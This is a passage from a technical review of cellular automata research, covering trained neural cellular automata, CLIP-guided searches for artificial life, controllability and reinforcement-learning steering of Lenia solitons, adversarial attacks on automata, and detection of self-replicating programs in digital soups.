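Hartl and colleagues trained one control for width and another for height on a single picture of a blue fish, using every combination of five widths and five heights between 25 and 49 cells. They then tested sizes from 15 to 57 cells, with 16 runs at each. The controls worked at sizes between and somewhat beyond those used in training, and they transferred to other pictures. Hartl and colleagues judged the results by comparing image features extracted by a neural network, because the squared error used in training mostly reflected the size of the picture.

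This transfer depends on the shared base weights, so an operator has to plan for it. Hartl and colleagues obtained their shared weights by training on 120 emoji together.

Montero, Najarro and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Developmental Scaffoldings to Guide Self-Organisation*, put the instructions into the starting state. The grid starts with a pattern that fills it, rather than with one seed cell. A second network, trained together with the rule, produces this pattern by calculating a colour for each position. The cells have no built-in sense of direction, so the starting pattern has to supply it.

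The system learned 20 emoji this way. Its starting patterns often had the same symmetries as the targets but little of their detail. A more powerful pattern network led to better final pictures, but its starting patterns were no closer to the targets. Montero and colleagues conclude that a good starting pattern makes the picture easier for the automaton to reach, without necessarily being close to it.

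The researchers compared this system, which uses starting patterns, with a goal-guided NCA. During training, each cell in both systems updated 75% of the time. When the researchers lowered this rate to as little as 25%, the system with starting patterns became only slightly less accurate, while the goal-guided one quickly failed. The goal-guided NCA had more steps to finish, but it had to work out positions from the edges of the grid, so the test does not show that goal signals are always fragile. Noise during training also mattered, because both systems did much worse when cells skipped updates if every cell had updated at every training step. In that case, the difference between the two systems was not significant.

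Starting patterns also increased the number of pictures that a small rule could store. Montero and colleagues trained systems of about 1,400 to 1,500 parameters on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 pictures. Accuracy fell as the number of pictures rose, but less with starting patterns. They had expected such a system to reach new, similar pictures more easily, but they describe those results as "underwhelming". They trained without a pool, so it is unclear how long the pictures last.

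### Searching with a text prompt

Gradient training needs a rule that small changes can improve and a loss that expresses the target. A search needs only a way to score each candidate. In the 1990s, genetic algorithms found rules for density classification by scoring each candidate on its share of correct answers, but it is much harder to write a formula for whether a pattern looks like a caterpillar.

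Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, used a vision-language model for this. Their method is called ASAL, short for Automated Search for Artificial Life. It relies on CLIP, a model that converts pictures and text into lists of numbers and gives similar lists to a picture and a text that match. The score is

score(θ) = similarity(CLIP(picture after T steps), CLIP(prompt))

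where θ stands for everything the search may change. In Lenia, θ has 45 numbers for the rule and 3,072 for the starting pattern. An evolutionary algorithm tries a batch of settings, scores them, and chooses the next batch around the best. To get a sequence of events, the researcher gives a prompt for each of several times and ASAL averages the scores.

ASAL can sometimes work without a search of this kind. Because CLIP is a neural network, Kumar and colleagues could train NCAs on its score with gradients. They also tried all 262,144 rules that resemble the Game of Life, looking for novelty by scoring each frame on how much it differed from its closest match among the earlier frames. The Game of Life ranked in the top 5%.

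Some prompts failed, often because the simulation could not produce the requested shape. In Particle Life, where particles of several types attract and repel one another, a caterpillar appeared only with at least 1,000 particles, and a better search would not have found one with fewer.

The greater risk is that the picture matches the prompt but the mechanism does not. Kumar and colleagues asked for "one cell" followed by "two cells", and they write that the resulting rule "inherently enables self-replication". But CLIP scored only the pictures, so it could give the same score to a cell that builds a working copy of itself, a blob that splits once and never again, and a second blob that appears at the right time. With an NCA, the search may also adjust the function that turns cell states into colours, so part of the match could come from how the states are coloured.

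Kumar and colleagues show that one of their rules for a sequence of prompts also works from a different starting state, which makes it less likely that the rule is replaying a fixed animation. A stronger test would be to move one of the two cells to an empty grid and see whether it divides. Prompts such as "collective intelligence", one of Sakana AI's examples for a flocking simulation, are even harder to check. CLIP can measure whether a picture resembles pictures associated with those words, but not whether the flock solves any problem. Sakana AI, which helped to develop ASAL, says that more progress is needed before text alone can find truly fascinating worlds.

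A successful search may still leave the operator without a useful control. Kumar and colleagues gradually changed the parameters of one flocking simulation into those of another, and the simulations in between were disordered and resembled neither. Hartl and colleagues trained their size controls over a range of sizes, so the controls worked smoothly.

*Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (Baid, Erlebach and colleagues, 2025) extended ASAL by letting a second model, Gemma 3, choose the targets. After each search, Gemma 3 receives a video of the result and proposes the next prompt. Baid and colleagues ran eight rounds in Lenia from each of nine starting prompts.

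In one version, each search looked for a simulation that matched only the newest prompt. Novelty scores averaged 0.052 and rose by 0.009 ± 0.004 between the first round and the last. These runs changed abruptly. In one, a purple glider from the first round was gone by the second. In the other version, the simulation had to match all the prompts so far in order. This gave more coherent sequences, but the change in novelty was only 0.002 ± 0.004, too small to distinguish from zero. Gemma 3 also began to repeat prompts, proposing "fragment" in the last four rounds of a run that had started with a flower. In some runs, all activity disappeared and never came back.

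The gains are small for a method that doesn't let the operator choose the target. Baid and colleagues also measured novelty with CLIP, so their score, like ASAL's, may count a change in appearance as a new kind of behaviour.

### A checklist for a trained rule

These tests are cheap compared with the cost of relying on a rule that fails later:

1. Run the rule for much longer than in training, and record the hidden channels. One of Kvalsund and Stovold's geckos looked finished at step 60, but its hidden state took about 1,000 steps to settle. They followed the other two for 60,000 steps and found no clear sign that their motion was dying away.
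2. Damage the pattern in new ways. Change the shape, size and position of the cut, and make some cuts while the pattern is still growing. After it heals, check that it still responds to signals and recovers from a second cut.
3. Change the grid. Try a larger one, but also place the pattern near an edge and beside another pattern, since extra empty space is an easy test.
4. Train the rule several times from different random weights and report every result, including the failures.
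5. Repeat each signal dozens of times, at irregular intervals and in new positions. Send some signals while the pattern is healing.
6. Test the exact version that will be used. For their online demonstration, Mordvintsev and colleagues reduced the parameters and cell values to 8-bit numbers. Most rules still worked, but in a few cases they had to choose the best version from several training runs.
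7. If a search found the rule, test the supposed mechanism directly. A self-replicator, for example, should produce copies that can replicate too.

The measure of success also needs checking. A score that compares the whole grid with a fixed picture wrongly counts a gecko as a failure when it moves aside to keep its shape. Stovold suggests sliding a picture of one gecko across the grid to look for matches. It would still be difficult to turn those matches into a single number for how many geckos are alive and how well they have grown.

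## Steering a running system from outside

An operator who cannot retrain a rule already in use can still change cell states while the system runs, though perhaps in only a few cells. For some simple automata, a short calculation shows in advance whether such changes can produce any desired pattern. No such calculation exists for Lenia or for a typical NCA, so researchers have trained controllers by trial and error. They have also used similar access to make trained patterns do things their designers never intended.

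### Control from the edge

Engineers call a system *controllable* if suitable inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. The idea comes from Rudolf Kalman, who also found a simple test for it in linear systems. In *Toward a Boundary Regional Control Problem for Boolean Cellular Automata*, Bagnoli, El Yacoubi and Rechtman (2016) similarly asked whether someone could make any chosen pattern appear inside a region of a row of two-state cells by setting only the cells at the region's edges.

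Rule 90 makes a good first case. It sets a cell to 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and to 0 otherwise. Take a region of three cells, a, b and c. At each step the operator chooses the value u (0 or 1) of the cell to the left of a, while the cell to the right of c always stays at 0. In arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, one step is

new a = u + b

new b = a + c

new c = b

If s stands for the three cells together, this is s(t+1) = A s(t) + B u(t), with

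```
    0 1 0        1
A = 1 0 1    B = 0
    0 1 0        0
```

The column B shows what flipping u changes one step later, which is only cell a. Multiplying by A moves the change forward another step, so AB shows its effect after two steps and A²B its effect after three:

B = (1, 0, 0)

AB = (0, 1, 0)

A²B = (1, 0, 1)

After three steps, the region holds

s(3) = A³ s(0) + A²B u(0) + AB u(1) + B u(2)

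The operator can reach all eight patterns because the three columns have rank 3 modulo 2. This means no column is a sum of the others, so adding them in different combinations gives all eight. The rank is 3 because only A²B affects c, only AB affects b, and B can then correct a.

To reach 111, the operator needs u(0) = 1 for cell c and u(1) = 1 for cell b. Cell a equals u(0) + u(2), so u(2) must be 0. Starting from 000, the region goes through 100 and 110 to 111. The same inputs work from every other start because A³ is zero for three cells, so the starting pattern has no effect after three steps. With four cells, the operator would have to know the starting pattern.

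Kalman's test extends this calculation to any number of cells, as El Yacoubi, Plénet and colleagues (2021) explain in *Some Control and Observation Issues in Cellular Automata*. The location of the control matters as well as the rule. If the operator could flip only the middle cell, the columns would be (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0). Cells a and c would always change together, so the operator could not reach half of the patterns. Good locations are harder to find in two dimensions. Bagnoli, Dridi and colleagues (2026), in *General control of linear cellular automata*, tried every way of placing four controls on a 4 × 4 grid with a linear rule and a limit of four steps, and only 224 of the 1,820 placements gave full control.

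Reaching a pattern is also easier than holding it. When the three-cell region is at 111, cell b has two live neighbours and becomes 0 at the next step whatever the operator does. The operator can hold only 000, with u = 0, and 011, with u = 1. Bagnoli, El Yacoubi and Rechtman (2016) give a general reason. The operator sets only the edge cells at each step, while the previous pattern determines the cells deeper inside. In a wide region, this leaves too few free choices to force an arbitrary sequence of patterns.

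### Why non-linear rules have no comparable test

The rank test works because flipping an input to a linear rule has the same effect whatever the other cells hold. If a rule instead multiplies two neighbours, x and y, flipping x changes the result only if y is 1. The columns then depend on the pattern at that moment, which depends on the starting pattern and all the earlier inputs, so no single set of columns covers every case.

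General tests exist for non-linear rules, but they list every configuration of the region and what can follow it, so the list doubles in length with each extra cell. Most rules are non-linear. El Yacoubi and colleagues count only 16 of the 256 elementary rules as linear, including those that are linear apart from reversing every output.

Some non-linear rules are also easy to classify as controllable or uncontrollable. Rule 30 combines a cell and its right neighbour in a non-linear way, but flipping the left neighbour always flips the result. The 2016 paper proves that any rule with this property at one end of its neighbourhood is controllable from that side. The operator uses the earliest input to set the farthest cell and later inputs to set nearer ones. Under Rule 128, by contrast, a cell that is 0 stays 0 forever, so no input at the edge can switch it on. *New Characterization of regional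 controllability and controllability of deterministic cellular automata* (Dridi, 2025) proves that a rule is uncontrollable if it has "visibly blocking words", patterns that stop influence from passing through them.

For the remaining rules, researchers can still check one start and one target at a time. Bagnoli, Dridi and Fatès (2025), in *Regional Controllability of Cellular Automata as a SAT Problem*, wrote each check as a logical formula and gave it to a standard solver. They tested 88 rules, which represent all 256 once mirror images and colour reversals count as the same rule. They tested each rule with 40 cells, 100 steps and 100 random pairs of start and target. For the ten rules that pass on every change at one end of the neighbourhood, the solver always found a set of inputs. For every other rule, it found one for fewer than 10% of the pairs. The solver took about 20 milliseconds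 per answer on average.

Small regions are easier to control. Under rule 110, with no limit on the number of steps, about 79% of pairs were reachable in a region of nine cells, but only 60% in a region of thirteen. Bagnoli, Dridi and Fatès conjecture that for every rule outside the group of ten, this share falls to zero as the region grows.

Four of the ten controllable rules are non-linear: rules 30, 45, 106 and 154. These four, with their mirror images and colour reversals, are the only rules for which Israeli and Goldenfeld failed to find a coarse-graining. The overlap makes some sense, because a rule that passes on every change from one side leaves little information that a coarse-graining could safely discard. An operator can therefore have complete control over a system without having a simplified description of it.

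### A controller trained by trial and error

The rank test does not apply to Lenia, because its cells hold real numbers and its growth function is strongly non-linear. The orbium's varied reactions to random patches show that Lenia's patterns are also sensitive. Cvjetko and colleagues asked whether a program could learn where and when to make small changes to produce a desired outcome. They called their controller CARL, for "controlling Cellular Automata with Reinforcement Learning". Reinforcement learning adjusts a program by trial and error to increase the numerical reward it collects.

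CARL trains in 150-step episodes on a 64 × 64 grid. At the start of each episode, a goal sampler randomly draws a target between 0 and 200 for the grid's *mass* (the sum of its cell values), a penalty between 0 and 0.2 for each action, and one of 85 Lenia rules. Cvjetko and colleagues call the system *autotelic*, meaning it generates its own goals, although people chose the ranges it draws from. The grid starts with 20 random patches and no organised pattern.

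Each step then goes as follows:

1. The controller receives the last four grids, the target, the price, the step number and the parameters of the Lenia rule.
2. It picks a place and raises or lowers every cell within a radius of 5 by 0.3, or it does nothing. One action covers about 80 of the 4,096 cells.
3. The Lenia rule updates the grid once.
4. The controller receives its reward.

The reward is

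r = −√(|M − τ| / N) − c (if the controller acted)

where M is the mass, τ the target, N the number of cells and c the price. At a price of 0.1, one action costs as much as one step with a mass error of about 41. An action is therefore worth its price if it removes an error that would have lasted for many steps.

A soliton with the right mass keeps the error low without further action, so creating one is an efficient way to get a good reward. Cvjetko and colleagues could therefore encourage solitons without having to define them in this formula.

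### Creating solitons

To count solitons, Cvjetko and colleagues let the grid run for 5,000 steps without intervention after each episode. A grid passed if its mass was above zero but below 10% of the maximum. They looked at many that passed and found no patterns spread across the whole grid. They did not check whether the solitons moved or could survive a disturbance.

The main evaluation covered about 208,000 episodes across all 85 rules, with targets and prices up to twice those used in training. CARL created solitons most often when the target mass was between 100 and 150. It almost never did so at very low targets, probably because such small masses fade without constant support. At high targets, it often made several solitons whose masses added up to the target.

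Cvjetko and colleagues also tested simpler methods at a penalty of 0.1. One did nothing, and another acted at random. Others added or removed mass as the target required, either at random places or where mass already existed, and some of these acted only when the error exceeded 10%. CARL had a higher success rate than all of them and found solitons under more of the rules, though the paper plots the rates without stating them. The comparison shows that where a method acts matters, since the mass-based methods also used the target. But none of these methods is a serious search for solitons, like the evolutionary searches that found many of Chan's species, and Cvjetko and colleagues had chosen the 85 rules because they were known to support solitons.

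A penalty for each action discourages the controller from acting but doesn't limit how often it can act. CARL acted less often when actions were penalised, but it created solitons about as often. Cvjetko and colleagues suspect that varying the penalty during training was crucial, with no penalty encouraging exploration and a high penalty favouring patterns that sustain themselves. Training another controller without penalties would test this.

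CARL also coped with several changes that it had not met in training:

- **Different actions.** The experimenters changed the radius and strength of its actions without giving it the new values. It adapted well when radius times strength stayed about the same, and failed completely when the actions were too weak to sustain any mass.
- **Different scales.** They changed the radius of Lenia's neighbourhood and rescaled the grid, actions and targets to match. The success rate fell, especially at small radii, but was still well above that of doing nothing.
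- **New rules.** They tried seven kernels absent from training, each with 861 combinations of μ and σ. CARL found solitons under all sorts of new settings, but its success varied considerably from kernel to kernel.

The tests on new rules produced maps of where solitons can exist. A success on a map is solid evidence that a soliton exists there, because the pattern lasted 5,000 steps on its own. Where a map is blank, there may be no soliton, or CARL may have missed it.

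### Steering solitons, with and without a person

Cvjetko and colleagues trained a second controller to steer solitons that the first had created. The controller received a target direction and was rewarded for matching the soliton's movement to it and for preserving the soliton's mass. Training used 24 solitons and directions from two opposite quarters of the circle. The tests added 24 other solitons and the two remaining quarters, with 128 episodes of 200 steps for each combination.

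The score is the cosine of the angle between the actual and target directions, averaged over the episode. A perfect match scores 1, and movement in random directions averages 0.

| | Directions used in training | New directions |
|---|---|---|
| Solitons used in training | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| New solitons | 0.91 | 0.76 |

A constant error of about 25 degrees would give a score of 0.91, and one of about 40 degrees would give 0.76. The error after the turn is probably smaller, because the average includes the time the soliton takes to turn. According to Cvjetko and colleagues, the controller typically redirects a soliton with a brief push and then leaves it alone.

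In the last experiment, a person planned a soliton's route through a maze and steered it by changing the target direction and the penalty on actions in real time. The controller selected which cells to change. The walls were areas where cells always stayed at 0. The controller had no information about the maze beyond the Lenia grid, and its goal had stayed fixed within each training episode. It still turned solitons several times in one run without destroying their shape.

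This was a demonstration, and Cvjetko and colleagues do not report how many attempts reached the exit. Some solitons broke up or exploded when they hit a wall. Others lost their shape when a high penalty on intervening made the controller act too rarely. The controller generally could not repair a pattern once it had been disrupted, which is a serious limit because an operator will most need it when something has already gone wrong.

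### The same access used as an attack

CARL can redirect a soliton because small local changes have large effects on the whole system. An attacker who can change a few cells may be able to exploit the same sensitivity. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata*, Randazzo, Mordvintsev and colleagues (2021) kept the rules of trained NCAs fixed and replaced some of their cells with "adversaries" that run a different trained rule.

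The easiest target was an NCA whose cells each classify the handwritten digit they form together. Adversarial cells learned to make all the cells classify the digit as an eight. They could not alter any other cell's rule, so they could influence the others only through the signals their neighbours received. Training the adversarial cells took about 2,000 steps, roughly a hundredth of what the original classifier had needed. When the experimenters removed them after 200 steps, most digits returned to the right answer, but some did not.

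*Adversarial Takeover of Neural Cellular Automata* (Cavuoti, Sacco and colleagues, 2022) let adversarial cells spread, whereas those in the experiments above stayed where the experimenters put them. Each type of cell had its own alpha channel, which only that type's rule could change, and new cells could grow only next to living cells of the same type. A cell's rule received only the sum of the two alpha values, so it could not directly distinguish the two types. To take over, the adversaries had to change the shared channels so that the original cells' own rule shut those cells down.

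| Original pattern | Intended change | Adversaries at the start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | vote for "eight" | 10% in training, 1% in a later test | often succeeded even with 1% |
| Lizard | lose its tail | 10%, fixed in place | tail gone, tail shortened, or pattern unstable |
| Lizard | turn red | 10%, fixed in place | no effect |
| Lizard | turn red | 60%, fixed in place | red at first, unstable later |
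| Lizard | turn red or lose its tail | 2 × 2 patch, spreading | complete takeover |
| Bug | become a butterfly | 2 × 2 patch, spreading | complete takeover |
| Decaying lizard | stop decaying | 3 × 3 patch, spreading | pattern preserved |
| Decaying butterfly | stop decaying | 3%, scattered and spreading | pattern preserved |
| Decaying firework | stop decaying | about 50%, scattered and spreading | pattern preserved |

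Both papers present example runs and do not count successes over repeated trials, so the table shows what an attack can achieve but not how reliably. In the experiment by Cavuoti and colleagues, the adversaries displaced the original cells only after training penalised them for every original cell that remained.

Randazzo and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for why the digits were so much easier to subvert than the lizard. The digit underneath the cells could change at any time during training, so every cell had to stay ready to change its classification in response to a distant signal. The lizard's cells only ever had to form one pattern. If this is right, training a pattern to respond to an operator's signals may also make it more vulnerable to false ones. But the two NCAs differ in other ways too, and nobody has isolated the effect of this difference. A direct test would be to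 train two lizards that differ only in whether they respond to signals, then attack both.

How quickly the original pattern decayed also mattered. Cavuoti and colleagues introduced their adversaries at step 60. The lizard decayed at around step 200, which left time for nine cells to spread through the body. The firework exploded at around step 140, and saving it required about half the cells.

An attacker may not need a very different rule. When Cavuoti and colleagues penalised differences from the original weights, they found adversaries with similar parameters that still turned the lizard red. Smaller starting groups required larger changes. Someone comparing the two sets of parameters might therefore dismiss the difference as harmless.

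### Changing states in every cell

Randazzo and colleagues tried another attack that leaves every cell's rule unchanged. At each step, they multiplied the 16 numbers in every living cell by the same 16 × 16 table, which had 136 adjustable numbers because it was symmetric. They trained tables to give the lizard a red or blue body or to remove its tail, legs or head. The tables worked on both seeds and fully grown lizards. When they stopped applying the tables, the lizard returned to its original form.

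The red lizard shows most clearly that resistance to one kind of interference is poor evidence of resistance to another. Replacing 10% of the cells had failed completely, but changing every cell's state succeeded without replacing any.

The tables also gave the experimenters a dial. If A is the table that removes the tail and I is the table that changes nothing, the mixture

A_k = kA + (1 − k)I

removes more of the tail as k goes from 0 to 1. Negative values of k made the tail *longer*, which nobody had trained for, but going too far in that direction made the lizard grow without limit. Combining the tables for "no tail" and "no legs" gave almost the intended shape, though the lizard also began to drift up or down the grid. Removing the head took the white colouring on the back with it. Such side effects suggest that the hidden channels do not store body parts separately.

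Neither paper tested a defence. Training with damage presumably helped the lizard recover after an attack ended, but it did not stop the attack from working while it lasted. Someone who can read the whole grid could recompute each cell's update from its neighbourhood and flag any cell whose new state does not match. The complete rule is available, so this takes about as much computation as running the automaton a second time. The check would catch both kinds of attack, except for changes that the rule's own randomness could have produced. It would not work where each cell is a separate physical device and nobody can see all their states.

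### Steering without an explanation

CARL's results show that a controller can work even though nobody has explained why a soliton moves as it does. Cvjetko and colleagues point out that Lenia suits this kind of control because the controller has access to the whole grid, the rule is deterministic and the actions are simple. Being able to restart the system is just as important. The first controller's two million training steps amount to about 13,000 episodes, and destroying a pattern in one of them had no lasting effect. An operator with an exact copy of a system can train a controller this way before touching the original. If the copy is imperfect, the controller may learn tricks that work only on the copy.

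Understanding Lenia's symmetry would still have helped. Its kernel is circular, so on a square grid, turning a soliton north-west is the same task as turning one north-east, rotated by 90 degrees. The second controller did not learn this, which is why its score fell from 0.91 to 0.81 for new directions. A user could rotate the grid before passing it to the controller, then rotate the chosen action back. This would turn the new directions into ones the controller was trained on, so it should need no further training.

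Without an explanation, it is also hard to know whether a controller is steering toward the outcome the operator intended. CARL met its mass target with groups of small solitons, which the reward did not distinguish from a single large one. The controller is also no easier to interpret than the system, with about 800,000 parameters, far more than the Lenia rule has. An operator who uses it to avoid studying Lenia depends on two systems that nobody can fully explain.

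CARL's solitons had to last for 5,000 steps on their own, but its steering scores cover only the 200 steps during which the controller was active, so they don't show what happens after control stops. The altered lizards returned to normal as soon as the interference ended, whereas some of the digits stayed misclassified. An operator should therefore test a steered system both during control and after releasing it. With an NCA, this includes comparing the hidden channels with those of an unsteered pattern, because the hidden channels may not recover even when the image does.

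## Detecting when a soup begins to replicate

A soup of small programs has no target to compare it with, unlike a grid used to grow a lizard or steer a soliton. An operator therefore has to notice a new kind of behaviour without knowing in advance what it will look like. Researchers have mostly studied this problem with self-replication, which happens in two stages. First, one program becomes able to copy itself. Then, if its copies survive, they take over the soup. A measure may give early warning of either event, show that it has happened, or help to explain it. Detecting the first replicator also gives early warning of a takeover.

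### From random bytes to copies

Experimenters started older systems such as Tierra with a hand-written replicator. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started with random bytes. Their soup held 131,072 (2^17) strings of 64 bytes, which they ran as programs in BFF, an extension of the minimalist language Brainfuck.

A BFF program has two pointers, called heads, that move along the string. Ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, which move a head, add or subtract 1, copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, or mark the start or end of a loop. The other values do nothing and can serve as data. A program has no separate input or output, so it reads and rewrites its own string.

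In each epoch, the simulation does the following:

1. It draws random pairs of programs and joins each pair into one string of 128 bytes.
2. It runs the joined string from the first byte until the program ends or has read 8,192 characters.
3. It cuts the string in the middle and returns both halves to the soup.

The simulation also changes bytes at random, at a default rate of 0.024%. Nothing in it scores or copies programs, but if code in the first half happens to copy itself over the second half, two copies go back into the soup.

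One replicator from these runs contains the loop `[{.>]`. On each pass, the loop moves the write head one place left, copies the byte under the read head, and moves the read head one place right. It fills the other program from the far end, so the copy is reversed. The replicator is a palindrome, so the reversed copy is identical to the original.

Replicators took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within about 16,000 epochs. Some takeovers came almost immediately and others much later. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran three more sets of 1,000 runs to find out where the replicators came from.

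| Type of run | Epochs | Soups taken over |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16,000 | about 40% |
| No mutation, fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 | about 50% |
| Standard, but short | 128 | 0.3% |
| One hand-written replicator added | 128 | 22% |

The second row shows that random mutation isn't necessary. The third suggests that few soups had a replicator at the start, though a lone replicator can easily be destroyed before it spreads. The fourth row gives a rough correction for this. If 22% of single replicators take over, a takeover rate of 0.3% means that about 1.4% of soups had a replicator at the start or soon after, which is still far below 40%. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that most replicators arise because programs rewrite themselves and one another.

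### An alarm based on compression

To detect takeovers, they introduced a measure called *high-order entropy*:

high-order entropy = H − K/n

H is the Shannon entropy of the bytes, the average number of bits needed to store each one if we know only how common each value is. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the whole soup, and n is the number of bytes. No program can calculate K in general, so the researchers instead used the size of the soup after compression with Brotli, a standard compressor. The result is the number of bits per byte saved by patterns *between* bytes.

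Consider strings of 4,000 letters, and suppose that a compressor needs 80 bits to store "ABCD, 1,000 times".

| String | H | Compressed bits per letter | High-order entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D equally common, in random order | 2 | about 2 | about 0 |
| ABCD repeated 1,000 times | 2 | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| Only A | 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

High-order entropy is zero for noise and for a blank soup, and high for a soup full of copies of one varied program. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) repeated the measurement on BFF soups. High-order entropy rose from about zero to a lasting plateau when replication began, and stayed near zero in runs without it. The paper treats a high value as a necessary sign of replication but not as proof, because a regular pattern that never copies itself, such as the string of repeated ABCDs, can also produce one.

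High-order entropy also detects replication late, when the takeover is already well advanced. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used a value of 1 to mark the transition when they compared mutation rates. In an otherwise random soup, where each byte carries 8 bits, identical programs must fill about an eighth of the soup, or roughly 16,000 programs, to produce that value. If the copies double every epoch, a single replicator needs 14 epochs to reach that number and only three more to fill the soup. A lower threshold would detect replication a few epochs earlier but cause false alarms, because high-order entropy consistently rises during the first 1,000 epochs and then, on average, falls again.

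Operators have more time to detect a replicator if the programs have fixed positions. In one version, 32,400 programs sat on a 240 × 135 grid and interacted only with partners up to two cells away in each direction. Copies could spread at most two cells per epoch, so a replicator in the centre would need at least 60 epochs to reach the ends of the grid. An observer can also see where the spread began.

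### Tracing bytes and testing programs

To trace how a replicator arose, which high-order entropy does not show, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues labelled every byte with its original value and when and where it entered the soup. When a program copies a byte, the label is copied too. The soup starts with 2^23, or about 8.4 million, different labels. In a run without a takeover, this number gradually falls to about 3 million. During a takeover, it drops abruptly as high-order entropy rises, and a few labels come to dominate.

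Counting the labels is therefore another way to recognise a takeover, but the labels are more useful for explaining one. In one run, the researchers traced them back to the tape that held the first replicator at epoch 2,355 and to the interaction that had produced it. This replicator couldn't tolerate zeros. A period of "zero-poisoning" followed, and a different family of replicators eventually took over. An operator who wants this kind of history has to record labels from the start. They take eight times as much memory as the soup, but that is only 67 megabytes here.

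In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) test directly for replicators. They join a program to 64 random bytes, run the pair, take whatever is now in the second half, and join that to new random bytes. After five rounds, a replicator's code should still be intact and working. They repeat this in nine independent lines and count, for each half of the pair, how many of the 64 positions agree in at least three lines. The lower of the two counts is the program's score. A program that scores 48 or more counts as a replicator, and any threshold above about 20 gives similar results.

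The test can produce both false positives and false negatives. One program consisted almost entirely of two alternating byte values and shifted its copying code by two places each time it copied itself. It scored 56, although the code would eventually have wrapped round and been destroyed. The test deliberately ignores programs that copy themselves to a different position. It would also miss two programs that can copy only each other, because it pairs every candidate with random bytes.

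Each test takes 45 runs, so testing both programs after every interaction takes 90 times as much computation as the interaction itself. Testing a random 1% of the programs in every epoch instead takes about 59,000 runs, slightly fewer than the 65,536 needed to run the soup. If a family of replicators doubles every epoch, this sampling has a better than 99% chance of finding a member by the time there are 256 copies. That leaves nine more doublings before the soup is full, compared with three when high-order entropy is used for detection.

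### Which surprises remain

With this test, Knierim and colleagues could measure when the first replicator appeared, whether or not it took over. They asked whether pairing programs is an unusually good way to find a replicator, as *Computational Life* had suggested, by comparing it with generating random programs from scratch using different mixtures of byte values.

| Source of programs | Programs tested per replicator found |
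|---|---|
| BFF soup | 5,000,000 |
| All byte values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Byte values as common as those the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Half instructions, half other values | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it lets the heads start at the same place in the two programs. With a suitable mixture, blind sampling found replicators about 50 times faster than the soup did.

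This comparison is somewhat unfair to the soup, because a new random program replaces all 64 bytes, whereas an interaction changes only about one byte in 100 before a takeover. Knierim and colleagues therefore also mutated existing programs at that rate. They had to test 440 million programs per replicator when all byte values were equally likely, and 19 million when they used the soup's own mixture, both worse than the soup's 5 million. Only the two mixtures designed by hand did better, at 4.1 million and 990,000, and their designers knew which bytes were instructions and how long the programs were. Interaction is therefore a reasonable search method for someone who lacks this knowledge, but its success is not mysterious.

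Replicators can form without a history of smaller pieces being copied and joined into larger ones, though they had seemed to need it. Knierim and colleagues tested this by cancelling every interaction that joined pieces beyond a set level of complexity. Replicators still appeared, slightly more slowly under the tighter limits. They appeared even when all copying was forbidden, though it took 50 million epochs for the share of successes to reach 40%. The limits did stop replicators from taking over, so anyone who watched only for takeovers would have wrongly concluded that the limits prevented replicators from forming.

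Replicators still need interaction to take over the soup, since a program that mutates on its own cannot spread. The 2024 finding that replicators arise without background mutation also stands, but it showed only that interaction is sufficient to produce them. The newer experiments show that mutation is sufficient too.

### Replication alongside a task

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) added a goal, which was to calculate a polynomial such as n² + n. They ran 524,288 random 32-byte programs on a simulated Z80, an 8-bit processor, and divided them among 32 grids, each with its own polynomial.

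Before two programs interacted, the first ran alone on three random inputs between 0 and 15. If it got any of them wrong, the interaction went ahead with a probability of 0.3. If it got all three right, the probability was

p = 1 − 0.3 × k/512

where k is the average number of steps it took. A correct program that needed 256 steps therefore interacted 85% of the time.

This selection step gave programs a goal and rewarded them with more chances to interact, but it did not copy them. A program that solved its polynomial but couldn't copy itself would eventually be overwritten by one that could. Replication still had to arise from random bytes, mutation and interaction, and it did so in the same programs that learned to solve the tasks. Self-replication did not make them better at the tasks, since the population solved more of the harder polynomials in a control experiment where the simulation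 did the copying.

The earliest successful replicators used all 32 bytes for copying. As they spread, the number of solved tasks fell. Replicators built on LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, later replaced them. These needed only a few bytes for copying, which left room for calculation, and the number of solved tasks rose again. The same replacement happened more slowly without the tasks. High-order entropy is a poor guide to such a replacement because copies fill the soup before and after it.

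Cicala and colleagues tracked it by searching for byte sequences typical of each kind of replicator, such as the two bytes that encode LDIR. The counts for all the known kinds together closely matched the size of the population, so the search missed little. But the researchers had first found the sequences by inspecting finished runs, and this kind of search can't detect a new mechanism. It also produces false alarms. A random 32-byte program has 31 places where a given pair of bytes could occur, so about 250 of the programs contain the LDIR pair by chance at the start.

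A minority of programs evolved to behave differently when tested, stopping early if one of the processor's registers was not zero. During the task test, that register held the input, which was rarely zero, but in interactions it always held zero. Stopping early saved steps in the test without preventing the programs from copying themselves in interactions, and it became more common as the penalty for extra steps increased. That penalty is enough to explain the behaviour, without any pressure to hide replication. Even so, a replicator test that left a non-zero number in the register could have missed a working replicator, so such a test should reproduce the conditions of a real interaction exactly.

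### Warning before the first replicator

The direct test works only after a replicator exists. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* lists two related tasks as open problems, predicting when replicators will emerge and finding practical ways to identify them.

*Causal Architecture Dynamics Prior to Arrival of Self-replicators* (2026) measured a possible warning sign, "causal emergence", in a chemical model where assemblies of molecules can pass on their composition. Causal emergence is roughly how much the whole assembly determines beyond what its parts determine separately. Across 100 runs, the combined evidence showed higher values while assemblies were replicating, so the measure can be used to recognise replication. To serve as a warning, it would have to rise before replication begins and stay low in runs where no replicator follows.

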